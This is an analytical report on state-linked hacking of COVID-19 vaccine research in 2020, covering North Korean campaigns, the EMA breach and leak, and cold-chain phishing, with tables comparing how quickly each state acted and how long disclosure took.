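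The most specific evidence of what the hackers wanted comes from the Celltrion case. Simon Choi of the South Korean security group IssueMakersLab said they tried to get into an email account for queries about Remsima, an antibody drug that researchers were testing in severe COVID-19 cases. Staff who answer such an account have to open messages from strangers, so it was a fairly easy target. The account was more likely to contain doctors' questions than manufacturing data. Remsima was also a treatment, not a vaccine, so "vaccine makers" is too narrow a label for the organisations on these lists.

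Genexine told the *Journal* that it had found no evidence of a hacking attempt. It told Reuters that it knew of a site impersonating its login page but had recorded no direct attacks on its staff. Both statements can be true, because a hacker can copy a login page without touching the company's systems, so this kind of targeting may leave nothing in the victim's logs. Celltrion and the University of Tübingen said they had blocked the attempts against them. Satter and Stubbs couldn't determine whether any of the other attempts had succeeded.

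On 27 November, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told lawmakers that North Korea had tried to hack South Korean vaccine companies. DW's *N. Korea attempts to hack coronavirus firms* (2020) reports that the lawmakers called these attempts one of several "unreasonable" actions resulting from the North's "paranoia" about the virus. The NIS said the attempts had done no damage but didn't say how many companies the hackers had targeted, or which ones, according to Oman Observer's *S Korea foils North’s attempt to hack COVID-19 vaccine makers*.

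### The intrusions that Kaspersky found

The clearest evidence of successful attacks came in December, when Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that Lazarus had broken into a drug company on 25 September and a government health ministry on 27 October. Kaspersky named neither victim, but said the drug company was developing a COVID-19 vaccine and was authorised to produce and distribute such vaccines.

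At the drug company, the hackers installed a program called Bookcode, which let them run commands remotely. They copied the scrambled passwords (hashes) that Windows stores, and they used account details to reach a second machine. They also extracted a list of the company's users and computers. Hackers take these steps to spread through a network, and they may have been looking for the company's vaccine files. But Kaspersky didn't report that they had found or copied any research.

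At the ministry, the hackers compromised two Windows servers with a different program, wAgent. Its main component ran only in memory, where investigators are less likely to find it afterwards. The hackers also installed a version that would survive a restart, disguised it as part of an image-viewing tool and gave it the creation date of a genuine Windows file.

Kaspersky attributed both intrusions to Lazarus with high confidence. The wAgent debugging messages were almost identical to those in malware the group had used against cryptocurrency businesses. Kaspersky had also previously concluded that only Lazarus used Bookcode. The hackers used the same tool in both networks to collect information about users and computers, but this is weaker evidence because many other hackers use that tool.

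The researchers wrote that they couldn't identify how the hackers got in. One sentence in their post can be read as saying that the hackers reached the drug company through a South Korean software supplier, but it probably refers to an earlier attack in which the security company ESET had found Bookcode. Some later coverage understated what happened. DW's *South Korea* (2021) reported only that the hackers "tried to access" the drug company's network, but Kaspersky had seen the commands they ran inside it.

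### Did North Korea hack Pfizer?

On 16 February 2021, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) briefed the parliament's intelligence committee in private. Ha Tae-keung, an opposition member, then told reporters that "Pfizer was hacked". *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine know-how, lawmaker says* (Cha and Shin, 2021) reports that he didn't say when this happened or whether the hackers obtained anything.

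Other accounts of the same briefing differ. The first bulletin, Yonhap's *N. Korea attempted to steal COVID-19 vaccine, treatment technology via hacking* (2021), mentions only "a local drug manufacturer". IANS's *N. Korea hackers tried to steal Covid-19 vaccine tech* (2021), which draws on a later Yonhap report, mentions several South Korean manufacturers and includes a more cautious statement from Ha that North Korea is believed to have attacked Pfizer. He cites NIS documents and other sources he wouldn't identify. In a joint account reported by Na in *NIS*, Ha and Kim Byung-kee, the ruling party's secretary on the committee, described attempts to steal vaccine and treatment technology but named no company.

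The NIS said it hadn't named any drug company and called Ha's comments "wrong". Ha stood by them. According to the Associated Press' *S. Korea spy agency* (2021), he said the NIS had shown lawmakers documents stating that North Korea "stole Pfizer (vaccine information)" and had collected the documents at the end of the briefing. He also posted his notes online, which mentioned Pfizer and "vaccine data hacking", according to CNN's *South Korean lawmaker and spy agency dispute whether North Korean hackers stole*.

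The NIS and Ha may have been talking partly about different things. Part of the NIS's statement concerned only what its officials had said in the question-and-answer session, while Ha was describing a document, which he said was so clear that he hadn't asked about Pfizer aloud. But the agency also said it had named no companies in its report to the committee, which is hard to reconcile with Ha's account. Kim could have helped settle the matter, but his office didn't immediately reply to the Associated Press.

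Ha and the NIS both had possible political motives. Ha belonged to the main opposition party, and he suggested that the NIS wanted to avoid angering North Korea while the government was seeking better relations. Pfizer declined to comment. An attempt to hack Pfizer would not be surprising, given the other companies North Korean hackers had apparently targeted. The claim that they stole its data is much weaker, since it depends only on Ha's account of a document that the public can't see.

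The claim still spread quickly. ABC 17 News published an early version of the CNN story as *North Korean hackers stole Covid-19 data from Pfizer, South Korean lawmaker says*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Pfizer vaccine data* (2021) is more careful about whether the operation succeeded, but it lists Pfizer as a suspected victim based on Ha's statement and doesn't mention the NIS's denial. Someone counting entries in the tracker could easily give this case the same weight as the intrusions Kaspersky investigated.

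The table lists the reports by the earliest date each gives for the activity. Several rows probably describe the same attacks.

| Activity | First reported | Victims | Group and method | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2020 | 2 December | AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Genexine, Shin Poong, Celltrion | Probably Kimsuky; method not given | No known success | Bloomberg; CyberScoop |
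| From September 2020 | 2 December | The same six, Boryung, Beth Israel Deaconess, University of Tübingen | Suspected North Korean hackers; fake login pages | Some blocked, others unknown | Satter and Stubbs |
| 25 September 2020 | December | Unnamed vaccine developer | Lazarus; Bookcode malware | Compromised | Securelist |
| 27 October 2020 | December | Unnamed health ministry | Lazarus; wAgent malware | Compromised | Securelist |
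| Before November 2020 | Early November | Organisations including vaccine companies | Kimsuky; new spyware | Not given | Park |
| "Recent months" | 13 November | Seven companies in five countries | Strontium, password guessing; Zinc, fake job offers; Cerium, fake WHO emails | Most attacks blocked, some successful | Microsoft |
| "Recent weeks" | Late November | AstraZeneca staff | Suspected North Korean hackers; fake job offers with malware | Apparently failed | Reuters |
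| Not given | 27 November | South Korean vaccine companies | North Korean hackers; method not given | No damage, according to the NIS | Oman Observer |
| Not given | 16 February 2021 | Pfizer | North Korean hackers; method not given | Disputed | Associated Press |

### Why the known attacks cluster in autumn

The earliest date in the table is August, at least 203 days after the genome became public. North Korea had reason to worry about the virus well before then, since it closed its border in late January. If its hackers did wait until August to target vaccine and drug companies, they were far slower than Li allegedly was.

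One possible reason for the timing is that vaccine research became useful to North Korea later than to richer countries. In spring, a vaccine developer's files mostly held designs and early laboratory results, which were valuable to a state that could finish the work itself. By late summer, the files would also have shown which candidates were still promising and how to make them. In July, North Korea announced that it would try to develop its own vaccine, and Moderna began its large trial. If the attacks began in August, they followed both events within about two months.

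The approach of vaccine approval explains the timing of the break-in less well than it seems to. Lazarus broke into the drug company 45 days before the first efficacy results came out on 9 November, so the hackers can't have been reacting to those results. They may have been anticipating such results, since the trials were public knowledge.

It is unclear what North Korea could have done with the data. Kee Park, who directs Harvard Medical School's Korea Health Policy Project, told CNN that North Korean medical professionals had shown him they knew how to splice genes, but he doubted that the country could take the next steps. It probably had too few infected people to test a vaccine, and trials abroad would have been expensive and might have broken UN sanctions. Pfizer's vaccine also needed storage at about −75°C, which North Korea probably couldn't provide.

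These obstacles existed in both spring and autumn, so they don't by themselves explain why the hackers would start in autumn. Perhaps North Korea's leaders were more optimistic than Park, or hoped to copy an easier kind of vaccine. They could also have used the information without making a vaccine. The country was likely to depend on donated doses, and it would have wanted to know which vaccines worked and who was going to get them. This might explain the attack on a health ministry, which was an unlikely place to find instructions for making a vaccine.

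The best evidence for a real change in targeting comes from Mandiant's later report on APT43, its name for a group that largely corresponds to Kimsuky. Before October 2020, the group mainly spied on government offices, diplomats and think tanks concerned with the Korean peninsula. From then until October 2021, it directed a significant portion of its activity at health organisations and drug companies, most likely to support North Korea's response to COVID-19. This comparison with the group's earlier behaviour is more informative than a list of attacks. The *Wall Street Journal* put the start in August, but the group may have made a few attempts before shifting more of its effort in October.

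Lazarus, which usually steals money, was attacking organisations working on COVID-19 at about the same time. When two groups with such different habits start attacking the same kind of target within a couple of months, an order from their superiors seems more likely than a coincidence, but nobody has published such an order.

Perhaps North Korea wanted to sell what it stole. The *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted in KFF Health News' *Hackers And Fraudsters Target COVID Vaccines, Treatments*, wrote that the regime was after information "it could sell or weaponize". Cha and Shin reported that health experts thought the hackers might be more interested in selling the data than in making a vaccine. Selling it would avoid the problem of North Korea's limited factories and fit the timing, since buyers would presumably pay more for a vaccine that was close to working.

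But none of these reports identifies a buyer or an offer to sell. A buyer would have needed the capacity to make the vaccine and a way to explain to regulators where the data came from. North Korean hackers could also make money much more easily by stealing virtual assets than by selling vaccine files. The United Nations accused them of stealing virtual assets worth $316.4 million between 2019 and November 2020, according to CNN.

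The American security company CrowdStrike seems to have thought that North Korea's main motive was its own need for a vaccine. ITPro's *North Korea expected to increase cyber attacks due to COVID struggles* quotes the company's forecast that organisations working on COVID-19 treatments would be at high risk until North Koreans had wide access to a vaccine. If the hackers were stealing research to sell, vaccinating North Koreans would have done little to reduce that risk.

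The hackers may also have started earlier, with the public hearing about it late. Microsoft did not specify which months its post covered, and journalists probably looked harder for North Korean cases after it appeared. Becker's Hospital Review later reported, summarising research on another North Korean group, APT45, that several of the country's groups had targeted healthcare and drug companies in the "early stages" of the pandemic. That phrase could mean spring 2020, but someone looking back years later might also use it for the autumn.

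Late reporting probably explains some of the clustering, but not all of it. Kaspersky dated the two intrusions it reported from its own technical records, and the press reports gave start dates well before their publication. Mandiant was also already tracking APT43 when the group still focused on foreign policy. A few attempts on drug companies in spring may have gone unnoticed or unreported, but a North Korean effort as broad as the one in autumn would have been harder to miss, particularly since security companies were already exposing Vietnamese and Iranian operations in spring.

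## The European Medicines Agency breach and the vaccine cold chain

By autumn 2020, hackers could learn about a vaccine without attacking its maker, because regulators were reviewing the companies' files and logistics firms were preparing to move the doses. Two attacks on such organisations became public within a week of each other in December. One was a break-in at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union. The other was a phishing campaign against companies and public bodies in the cold chain, the refrigerated network that stores and transports vaccines.

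### What the hackers reached at the regulator

The EMA announced on 9 December that it had suffered a cyberattack, but gave few details. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), published the same day, said that hackers had accessed documents, stored on an EMA server, relating to the regulatory submission for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Five days later, Moderna's *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that the hackers had also accessed documents from its pre-submission discussions with the agency. Neither company found any sign that hackers had got into its own systems.

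In its updates over the following weeks, the agency referred only to documents belonging to "third parties". EMA first said the number of documents was limited, but a single regulatory document can be very long. It later said that the breach was confined to one IT application and that the hackers "primarily targeted" data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Hackers who had got in by chance would have had little reason to concentrate on the coronavirus, because the agency evaluates many kinds of medicine.

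A regulator's file contains much more than a published paper. A journal article on a vaccine trial usually takes up a dozen or so pages and reports mostly totals and averages. A company's application for approval can run to many thousands of pages, covering manufacturing quality, animal studies and human trials. A competitor would most want the section on manufacturing quality, which describes how the company makes the vaccine, which tests each batch must pass, what impurities are acceptable and how long the product lasts in storage. The section on human trials contains full study reports, with code numbers in place of volunteers' names. This fits Moderna's statement that its submission didn't identify any individual participants.

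The regulator then adds its own material, such as questions to the company and draft assessments. Some of this would have become public anyway, since the EMA publishes an assessment report on each vaccine it approves. A thief in November would have learned the agency's conclusions a month or two early, but the manufacturing details could otherwise have stayed confidential for years. Neither company said which parts of its file the hackers had opened.

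### How and when they got in

The EMA discovered the break-in when an employee's account logged in at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). Hackers were using the account and had somehow got past the one-time codes for two-step verification.

The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* later explained how the hackers might have done this. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a legal case study hosted by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, summarises the newspaper's account. The hackers first sent spear-phishing emails to selected EMA employees, posing as their colleagues. These emails installed malware that let the hackers read their victims' messages. In one message, they found a zip file containing a token for a new user. Employees used such tokens to link their accounts to a phone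 app that generated the login codes. The hackers linked a device of their own, so they could generate valid codes.

If this is right, the hackers didn't have to break the two-step system, because the EMA had emailed what was needed to set up the second step and the hackers were already reading the email. But the account comes from unnamed sources, and the agency's updates don't explain how the hackers got in.

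It is also unclear when the hackers got in. The day after the disclosure, EMA head Emer Cooke told a European Parliament committee that the agency had been under attack "over the last couple of weeks", according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’*, which would put the start in late November. But *De Volkskrant*'s sources said the hackers had access for more than a month. If they kept it until shortly before the disclosure, they got in by about 9 November, the day Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy results.

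Cooke was speaking early in the investigation and may have known only about the most recent logins, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth. The leaked emails date from November, but they don't settle the question, because someone who first opened a mailbox late that month could also have read the older messages in it.

Some later reports dated the hack too late. The agency disclosed it on 9 December, and the Italian security company Yarix gave that as the date of the hack itself, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*.

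### The leaked emails

Stolen documents appeared on hacking forums as early as 31 December 2020, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*. The EMA confirmed the leak on 12 January 2021. Three days later, it said the leaked material included confidential emails about evaluating vaccines, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of them in a way that could undermine trust.

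On 25 January, EMA explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected and combined messages from different users, taken screenshots from several mailboxes, and added titles. They had also published some documents incomplete or not in their original form. This is closer to hostile editing than to forgery. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) describes the manipulation as "designed to undermine trust in vaccines", a stronger claim about motive than EMA made.

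*Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a Dutch government analysis from early 2021, describes the leak in the most detail. It draws on the investigative outlet Follow the Money, which counted about 20 documents totaling some 900 pages. They included emails from the EMA's top managers, confidential staff reports and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Yarix had counted 50 files, perhaps because it counted attachments or screenshots separately.

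According to Follow the Money, the documents showed that EMA staff still had questions about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in late November and felt great pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. The outlet couldn't tell from the documents whether any questions had gone unanswered or whether the pressure had shortened the evaluation. A regulator is supposed to have questions a month before it approves a vaccine, but emails about those questions are easy to present as evidence of a cover-up.

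The EMA made this harder to correct by refusing to show journalists proof of the manipulation, citing the police investigation. As a result, outsiders couldn't easily tell which titles the hackers had added.

The leak seems to have had little effect in the Netherlands. The Dutch government's analyst found that conspiracy theorists and vaccine sceptics had shared news of the hack, mostly without the leaked documents, but that few other people paid attention. Willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The analyst still thought it was too early to rule out an effect, because the hackers had published only part of what they stole and might release more when the EMA approved AstraZeneca's vaccine.

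### The case against China and Russia

According to Reuters (2021), *De Volkskrant* reported on 6 March 2021 that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were behind attacks on the EMA, citing sources close to the investigation. The attacks were apparently separate. A longer version of the Reuters article, carried by The Health Master as *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, says that the Chinese spies got in through a German university in the first half of 2020 and that the Russians followed later that year. Engadget wrote that both countries had attacked in December, but later in the same article gave the correct order.

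If the Chinese intrusion happened, it came before any large COVID-19 vaccine trial had produced results, so the EMA couldn't have held a complete file on any of those vaccines. The spies might have found companies' early plans, or data on treatments. The public heard about the intrusion at least eight months after it began.

By then, the EMA and the companies had confirmed that hackers accessed vaccine documents, and the EMA had confirmed that some were leaked. When the newspaper's story came out, the EMA said only that a criminal investigation was continuing. The claims that there were two intrusions and that China and Russia were responsible therefore rested on unnamed sources. The claims are plausible, since investigators would be among the few people able to know, but nobody had published technical evidence that outsiders could check. At least in Reuters' account, the newspaper also didn't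 identify which Russian agency was responsible, so its story can't be used to link the breach to APT29 or Strontium.

In December, the German broadcasters WDR and BR had already suggested that a foreign power was behind the breach, and a source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that this was likely, DutchNews.nl reported. But these reports may have relied on some of the same people as *De Volkskrant*. Others pointed to Russia because the stolen documents had appeared on RuTor, a Russian website, but this is weak evidence because people from many countries can post on such sites. Russia's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moscow has repeatedly denied Western hacking allegations.

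The alleged route through a German university illustrates a wider problem. The European Court of Auditors warned that hackers can use a weaker EU body to reach a better-protected one, because EU bodies exchange information every day and share some systems. Only 45% of the 35 decentralised EU agencies it surveyed had an IT security strategy or plan approved by senior management. The EMA is a decentralised agency, but the auditors did not publish a separate result for it. A drug company can't solve this problem alone because it has to give its files to the regulator, much as an AI developer may have to give suppliers or outside evaluators access to a model.

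### The fake refrigerator orders

On 3 December, six days before the EMA disclosed its breach, IBM (2020) announced that its X-Force security researchers had found a phishing campaign against the vaccine cold chain. The US government passed on the warning that day in CISA's *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020).

The hackers posed as an executive of Haier Biomedical, a Chinese company that makes equipment for storing vaccines. Their emails asked for quotes under the Cold Chain Equipment Optimization Platform. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, uses this programme to supply poorer countries with better refrigerators. Haier Biomedical was a real supplier to the programme, so a recipient who checked the company's name would have found nothing wrong.

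The emails came with HTML files, which open in a web browser. The victim would see a blurred PDF and a login screen with their email address already filled in, as Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva describe in *The COVID-19 vaccine’s global cold chain continues to be a target*. If the victim typed their password to read the document, the password went to the hackers' server. The two IBM researchers thought the hackers wanted the passwords for later attacks, which would be another way of building up stored access. But IBM's findings concern the emails the hackers sent, so the recipients are known to have been targeted but not to have been compromised.

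IBM first reported that the campaign began in September 2020 and targeted organisations in six countries. SecurityWeek reported that one target was the European Commission's department for taxation and customs. Access to its email could have revealed how vaccines would cross borders. IBM later found 50 more files tied to emails sent to 44 companies in 14 countries across Europe, North and South America, Africa and Asia.

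The expanded list of targets went far beyond vaccine research. According to Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva, it included at least eight transport organisations, six in information technology and electronics, and others that made medical supplies or drug ingredients. Some of the files mentioned makers of solar panels, which power vaccine refrigerators, and petrochemical producers, whose by-products include dry ice. The hackers also wrote to named officials in European governments, including the head of prevention at a department in a central European country. Within companies, they approached chief executives, sales managers, purchasing managers and system administrators.

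Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva dated the newly found emails to 7–9 September, about two months before the first efficacy results. If the hackers were after COVID-19 vaccines, they were therefore preparing for a distribution effort that anyone could have predicted. The public first heard of the campaign on 3 December, 87 days after the earliest of these emails.

### Why IBM suspected a state

IBM said it couldn't firmly attribute the campaign, and it didn't name a country. It suspected a state partly because the hackers had chosen their targets precisely and knew the cold chain well. Their emails mentioned particular refrigerator models and a fairly obscure aid programme. IBM's researchers also saw no obvious way to make money from the scheme, according to a summary published by George Mason University. In their follow-up, Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva added that competition between countries for vaccines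 made a state operation more likely.

The argument about money isn't very convincing. Criminals often use fake requests for quotes to steal passwords, then use the victim's mailbox to redirect a payment or send a false invoice. The hackers' targets included purchasing managers and finance directors, who are ideal victims for this kind of fraud. The refrigerators are also weaker evidence of an interest in COVID-19 than they seem. Gavi had set up the programme before the pandemic, and ordinary vaccine refrigerators would have been far too warm for the Pfizer vaccine, though they could store some others.

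The targeting of public bodies is harder to explain as fraud, because a customs department and an official in charge of disease prevention would be more useful to a spy than to a thief looking for invoices. A state operation is therefore plausible, but the case for one is much weaker than the case against APT29, which intelligence agencies from three governments supported.

### Making vaccines, selling them and discrediting them

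A hacker who stole from a regulator or a refrigerator company could have wanted to copy a product. The most useful documents for copying a vaccine would be those on manufacturing. As an example from the cold chain, Dark Reading cited designs for solar-powered containers that keep vaccines cold where electricity is unreliable.

Information about vaccine purchases is useful even to hackers who cannot manufacture the vaccine. CCDCOE reported that, according to *De Volkskrant*'s sources, the Russian hackers were more interested in which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and how much, than in the vaccine itself. Russia had approved its own vaccine, Sputnik V, in August, so it needed customers more than a formula. A list of orders could have shown its salespeople which governments were still short of doses. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva similarly suggested that the cold-chain hackers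 might have wanted inside knowledge of countries' negotiations to buy vaccines.

The European Commission negotiated vaccine purchases for the EU, so the EMA was an unlikely place to find information about orders. But Yarix said the leaked files covered the vaccine's "commercial process" as well as its authorisation, so the agency may have held some.

An unguarded email from a manager can be more useful for disinformation than a production method. Disinformation also requires publishing the stolen material, whereas someone copying a vaccine or preparing a sales offer would normally want to keep the theft secret. The EMA had disclosed the breach about three weeks before the documents appeared, so publishing them did much less to reveal the theft. The hackers may have broken in to learn about vaccine sales and decided to leak the emails only after the breach was discovered.

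The leakers may also have been different people from the thieves. The Dutch government's analyst thought that discrediting public authorities was typical of states and that direct financial gain was probably not the only aim. But anti-vaccine activists who obtained the documents would have had the same reason to publish them, and could have added the misleading titles.

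## How soon each state turned to the new target

Stolen EMA documents appeared online on 31 December 2020, exactly a year after the first public notice of the Wuhan cluster. During that year, hackers linked to five states sought information on the virus or the vaccines and drugs against it. Their first known attempts came between six days and about seven months after the notice.

### Counting the days

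Xu Zewei allegedly told a Chinese intelligence officer on 19 February that he had broken into the Texas university's network. That was 50 days after the Wuhan notice, 39 days after the genome came out on 11 January, and 20 days after WHO declared an emergency. The first human vaccine trial began 26 days later.

Each firm's own announcement is a better starting point for timing the probes that Li Xiaoyu allegedly carried out. Prosecutors say he looked for weaknesses at a California biotech firm on 1 February, one day after it announced research on antiviral drugs. Williams reports in *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* that Gilead announced on 31 January that it was investigating remdesivir as a treatment for COVID-19, which makes Gilead a close match for the unnamed firm.

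The table lists the cases by date. The evidence column rates how well the public record supports each case's date and its connection to the virus.

| First known step | Date in 2020 | Days since Wuhan notice | Days since genome | Days since a more specific event | Evidence | State and strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT32 email to a Chinese ministry | 6 January | 6 | 5 before | None known | Firm date, doubtful purpose | Vietnam, moderate |
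| Li's probe of a Maryland biotech firm | 25 January | 25 | 14 | Under 7 (firm's announcement) | Moderate, untried charges | China, but no known order |
| Li's probe of a Massachusetts biotech firm | 27 January | 27 | 16 | At most 16 (firm's announcement) | Moderate, untried charges | China, but no known order |
| Li's probe of a California biotech firm | 1 February | 32 | 21 | 1 (firm's announcement) | Moderate, untried charges | China, but no known order |
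| APT29 attacks on vaccine developers | About 16 February | 47 | 36 | None known | Weak, one press report | Russia, strong |
| Compromise of the Texas university | 19 February | 50 | 39 | 20 (WHO emergency) | Moderate, untried charges | China, moderate |
| Phishing of WHO staff | 2 March | 62 | 51 | 12 (Iran's first announced cases) | Moderate | Iran, moderate |
| Rise in WellMess servers | 1–31 March | 61–91 | 50–80 | None known | Weak, victims unknown | Russia, strong |
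| Phishing of a Gilead executive | April | 92–121 | 81–110 | 61–90 (Gilead's announcement) | Strong | Iran, moderate |
| Compromise of a Canadian company | About 15 April | 106 | 95 | 30 (first human trial) | Strong | None named |
| Targeting of six drug companies | August | 214–244 | 203–233 | 5–35 (Moderna's large trial) | Moderate | North Korea, moderate |
| Cold-chain phishing | 7 September | 251 | 240 | 63 before first efficacy results | Firm date, doubtful purpose | None named |
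| Lazarus break-in at a vaccine developer | 25 September | 269 | 258 | 60 (Moderna's large trial) | Strong | North Korea, strong |
| EMA breach | About 9 November | 314 | 303 | 0 (first efficacy results) | Weak on the date | Russia, weak |

Vietnam's hackers moved first, on 6 January, but they were probably after news of the outbreak, since there was no vaccine research to steal yet. China was the first state to target research. Russia and Iran seem to have followed within weeks, though the dates are too uncertain to say which moved sooner.

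Official accusations came well after the attacks began. The FBI and CISA accused China on 13 May, 123 days after the genome was published, and the advisory on APT29 came out on 16 July, after 187 days. Using those dates as the start of the attacks would overstate China's delay by at least 84 days and Russia's by at least 107.

The 14-day figure for China depends on counting a search for weaknesses as a hostile step. That seems reasonable, since a senior Justice Department official said such searches usually come before an attempted hack (CNN, 2020). Prosecutors used a vaguer word, "reconnaissance", for what Li did to the Massachusetts company. Security experts told Reuters that it can mean anything from probing a public website to picking out important accounts after entering a network, according to Claims Journal. Prosecutors didn't allege that Li got inside the company's network, but if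 he did, the first known compromise came 16 days after the genome was published instead of 39.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called the accusation about Moderna "baseless", arguing that China led the world in developing a coronavirus vaccine and had no need to steal one. Even if China was ahead in July, when he said this, it is a poor argument about January, when nobody had a vaccine in human trials.

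### Why the true start was probably earlier

The first known attack is only the earliest one that somebody noticed, dated, attributed and made public. Suppose a group makes one attempt a week on coronavirus laboratories, and each attempt has a 10% chance of becoming public knowledge. On average, the first known attempt will be the tenth, nine weeks after the real start. If the chance is 50%, the average delay falls to one week. In general, if each attempt has probability *p* of becoming public, the average delay is (1/*p* − 1) times the gap between attempts.

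The 10% is invented, and the real figure must vary widely between hackers. It was probably high for Li, because the FBI could apparently follow much of what he did, so 25 January may be close to when he really started. But we can't tell from his case when other Chinese hackers started.

The known cases also over-represent hackers who were easy to catch. APT32, Charming Kitten and the North Korean groups all reused servers or domains that researchers had already tied to them. A group that set up new servers for each operation, or read a scientist's email with an old password, would mostly be missing from the table. The intelligence services of the countries that published the accusations would mostly be missing too.

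The measured lags are too long if earlier attacks were missed. They can also be too short if an attack's timing was a coincidence, as may be true of APT32's email of 6 January. Coincidence is less likely to explain Li's three probes of newly announced projects.

We also can't infer from the table how fast a typical state would respond, because many states probably never targeted the research and so have no lag to measure.

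### What shortened the delay

The fast cases suggest several ways in which states and their hackers saved time.

Governments most commonly gave an existing team a new target. Nearly all the groups that researchers could identify had been hacking for years, so their governments didn't have to recruit anyone or build tools from scratch. APT32 used a domain that was already running in December 2019, and Charming Kitten added WHO officials to an existing impersonation campaign. The WellMess malware dates from 2018 or earlier. Having a team ready made a fast response possible but didn't guarantee one. North Korea also had experienced groups, but their known attacks on drug companies didn't begin until August.

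Contractors can save more time because they may start work before the state has decided what it wants. Li and Dong had allegedly been hacking for more than ten years, and when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges, its official John Demers described such hackers as criminals "on call" to work for the state. If Li was only guessing at what the state wanted when he probed the coronavirus companies, he did not have to wait for an order.

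In the Texas case, an intelligence officer allegedly gave orders, and he may have had more than one contractor available. Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, describes Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, as the director of Shanghai Firetech, whereas Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock. If Zhang already held that position in 2020, the operation involved people from two companies. But all the evidence that contractors sped up the response concerns China, so it doesn't help explain how Russia or Iran moved quickly.

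Public announcements made it easier to choose a target. Li's three early probes came 14, 16 and 21 days after the genome was published, but at least two of them came within a week of the targeted company's own announcement. That timing fits someone who was following the news, as the U.S. Department of Justice says the pair did. A list of vaccine and drug companies drawn up when the genome came out would not explain why the probes followed the announcements so closely. Prosecutors also wrote that the pair typically stole the kind of information a victim was best known for, so a company that became known for coronavirus work would have been a natural choice.

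Attackers respond to announcements at different speeds. The fake login page targeting Gilead's executive appeared 61 to 90 days after the company announced its remdesivir research. The Iranian hackers may have become interested only when trials suggested that the drug worked, or when Iran's own outbreak became severe.

Hackers can pick a company on the day of its press release, but breaking in usually takes longer, and can take weeks if they rely on newly published flaws. In one of the few cases where we can estimate the delay, Li allegedly used a flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software to plant web shells at a US biomedical research agency on 20 October 2018. The flaw had become public in September, 20 to 49 days earlier.

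Existing access would remove that wait, but there is little evidence that it sped up the hackers' response to the virus. APT29 may have kept passwords for later, and Xu may have been inside the Texas network before the pandemic, but neither is established. Defenders can also close off old access. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI and network defenders several times stopped Li and Dong from getting back into earlier victims' networks.

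Network access that states had gained earlier may have mattered more than the public evidence suggests, but existing teams, contractors and press announcements are enough to explain the fast responses that we know about.

### Why the North Korean cases come later

North Korea's known attacks on drug companies began at least 203 days after the genome came out. If we count from the start of Moderna's large trial on 27 July, the lag is 5 to 35 days, and North Korea looks about as fast as China. This starting point makes sense if files from late-stage development were the first that North Korea could use.

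But this argument risks being circular. 2020 had so many milestones that almost any attack came shortly after one, and the case for measuring North Korea's delay from late July depends partly on knowing that its attacks came in August. China, Russia and Iran didn't wait for the large trials, so it is safer to say that North Korea was slow to respond when the research became more valuable, either because it had little use for early results or because its leaders gave the order late.

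Undetected attacks could explain some of the difference. But North Korea's lag could only have been as short as the 39 days in the Texas case if investigators missed at least 164 days of activity by groups that security companies were already tracking, which is unlikely.

### How long the public waited

The disclosure lags vary even more than the onset lags.

| Hostile step | First public report | Disclosure lag in days |
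|---|---|---|
| Copy of the WHO's email system, about 13 March | 23 March 2020 | 10 |
| Phishing of a Gilead executive, April | 8 May 2020 | 8–37 |
| EMA breach, about 9 November | 9 December 2020 | 30 |
| Phishing of WHO staff, 2 March | 2 April 2020 | 31 |
| Compromise of a Canadian company, about 15 April | June 2020 | At least 47 |
| Lazarus break-in at a vaccine developer, 25 September | December 2020 | 67–97 |
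| Cold-chain phishing, 7 September | 3 December 2020 | 87 |
| APT32 email, 6 January | 22 April 2020 | 107 |
| APT29 attacks, from mid-February or March | 16 July 2020 | 107–151 |
| Li's probe of a Maryland biotech firm, 25 January | 21 July 2020 | 178 |
| Compromise of the Texas university, 19 February | 8 July 2025 | 1,966 |

At least six of the eleven operations took more than two months to become public. The list leaves out operations that are still secret, so the true average delay was longer than the average for these eleven.

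Fake login pages tended to become public fastest because outside researchers can find them without the victim's help. A break-in usually leaves its traces inside the victim's network, where only the victim and investigators can look. The EMA breach became public sooner than most break-ins because the agency announced it.

The public received a general warning about China before it learned of any particular case. The FBI and CISA accused China 84 days after Xu allegedly confirmed the Texas compromise and 109 days after Li's first alleged probe. An FBI deputy assistant director had given an even vaguer warning by 22 April, when a report by Henderson and colleagues cited the official's public statements that hackers had targeted medical research. A laboratory that heard those statements would have known of the danger no more than 63 days after the Texas compromise, but not what to look for in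 its own logs.

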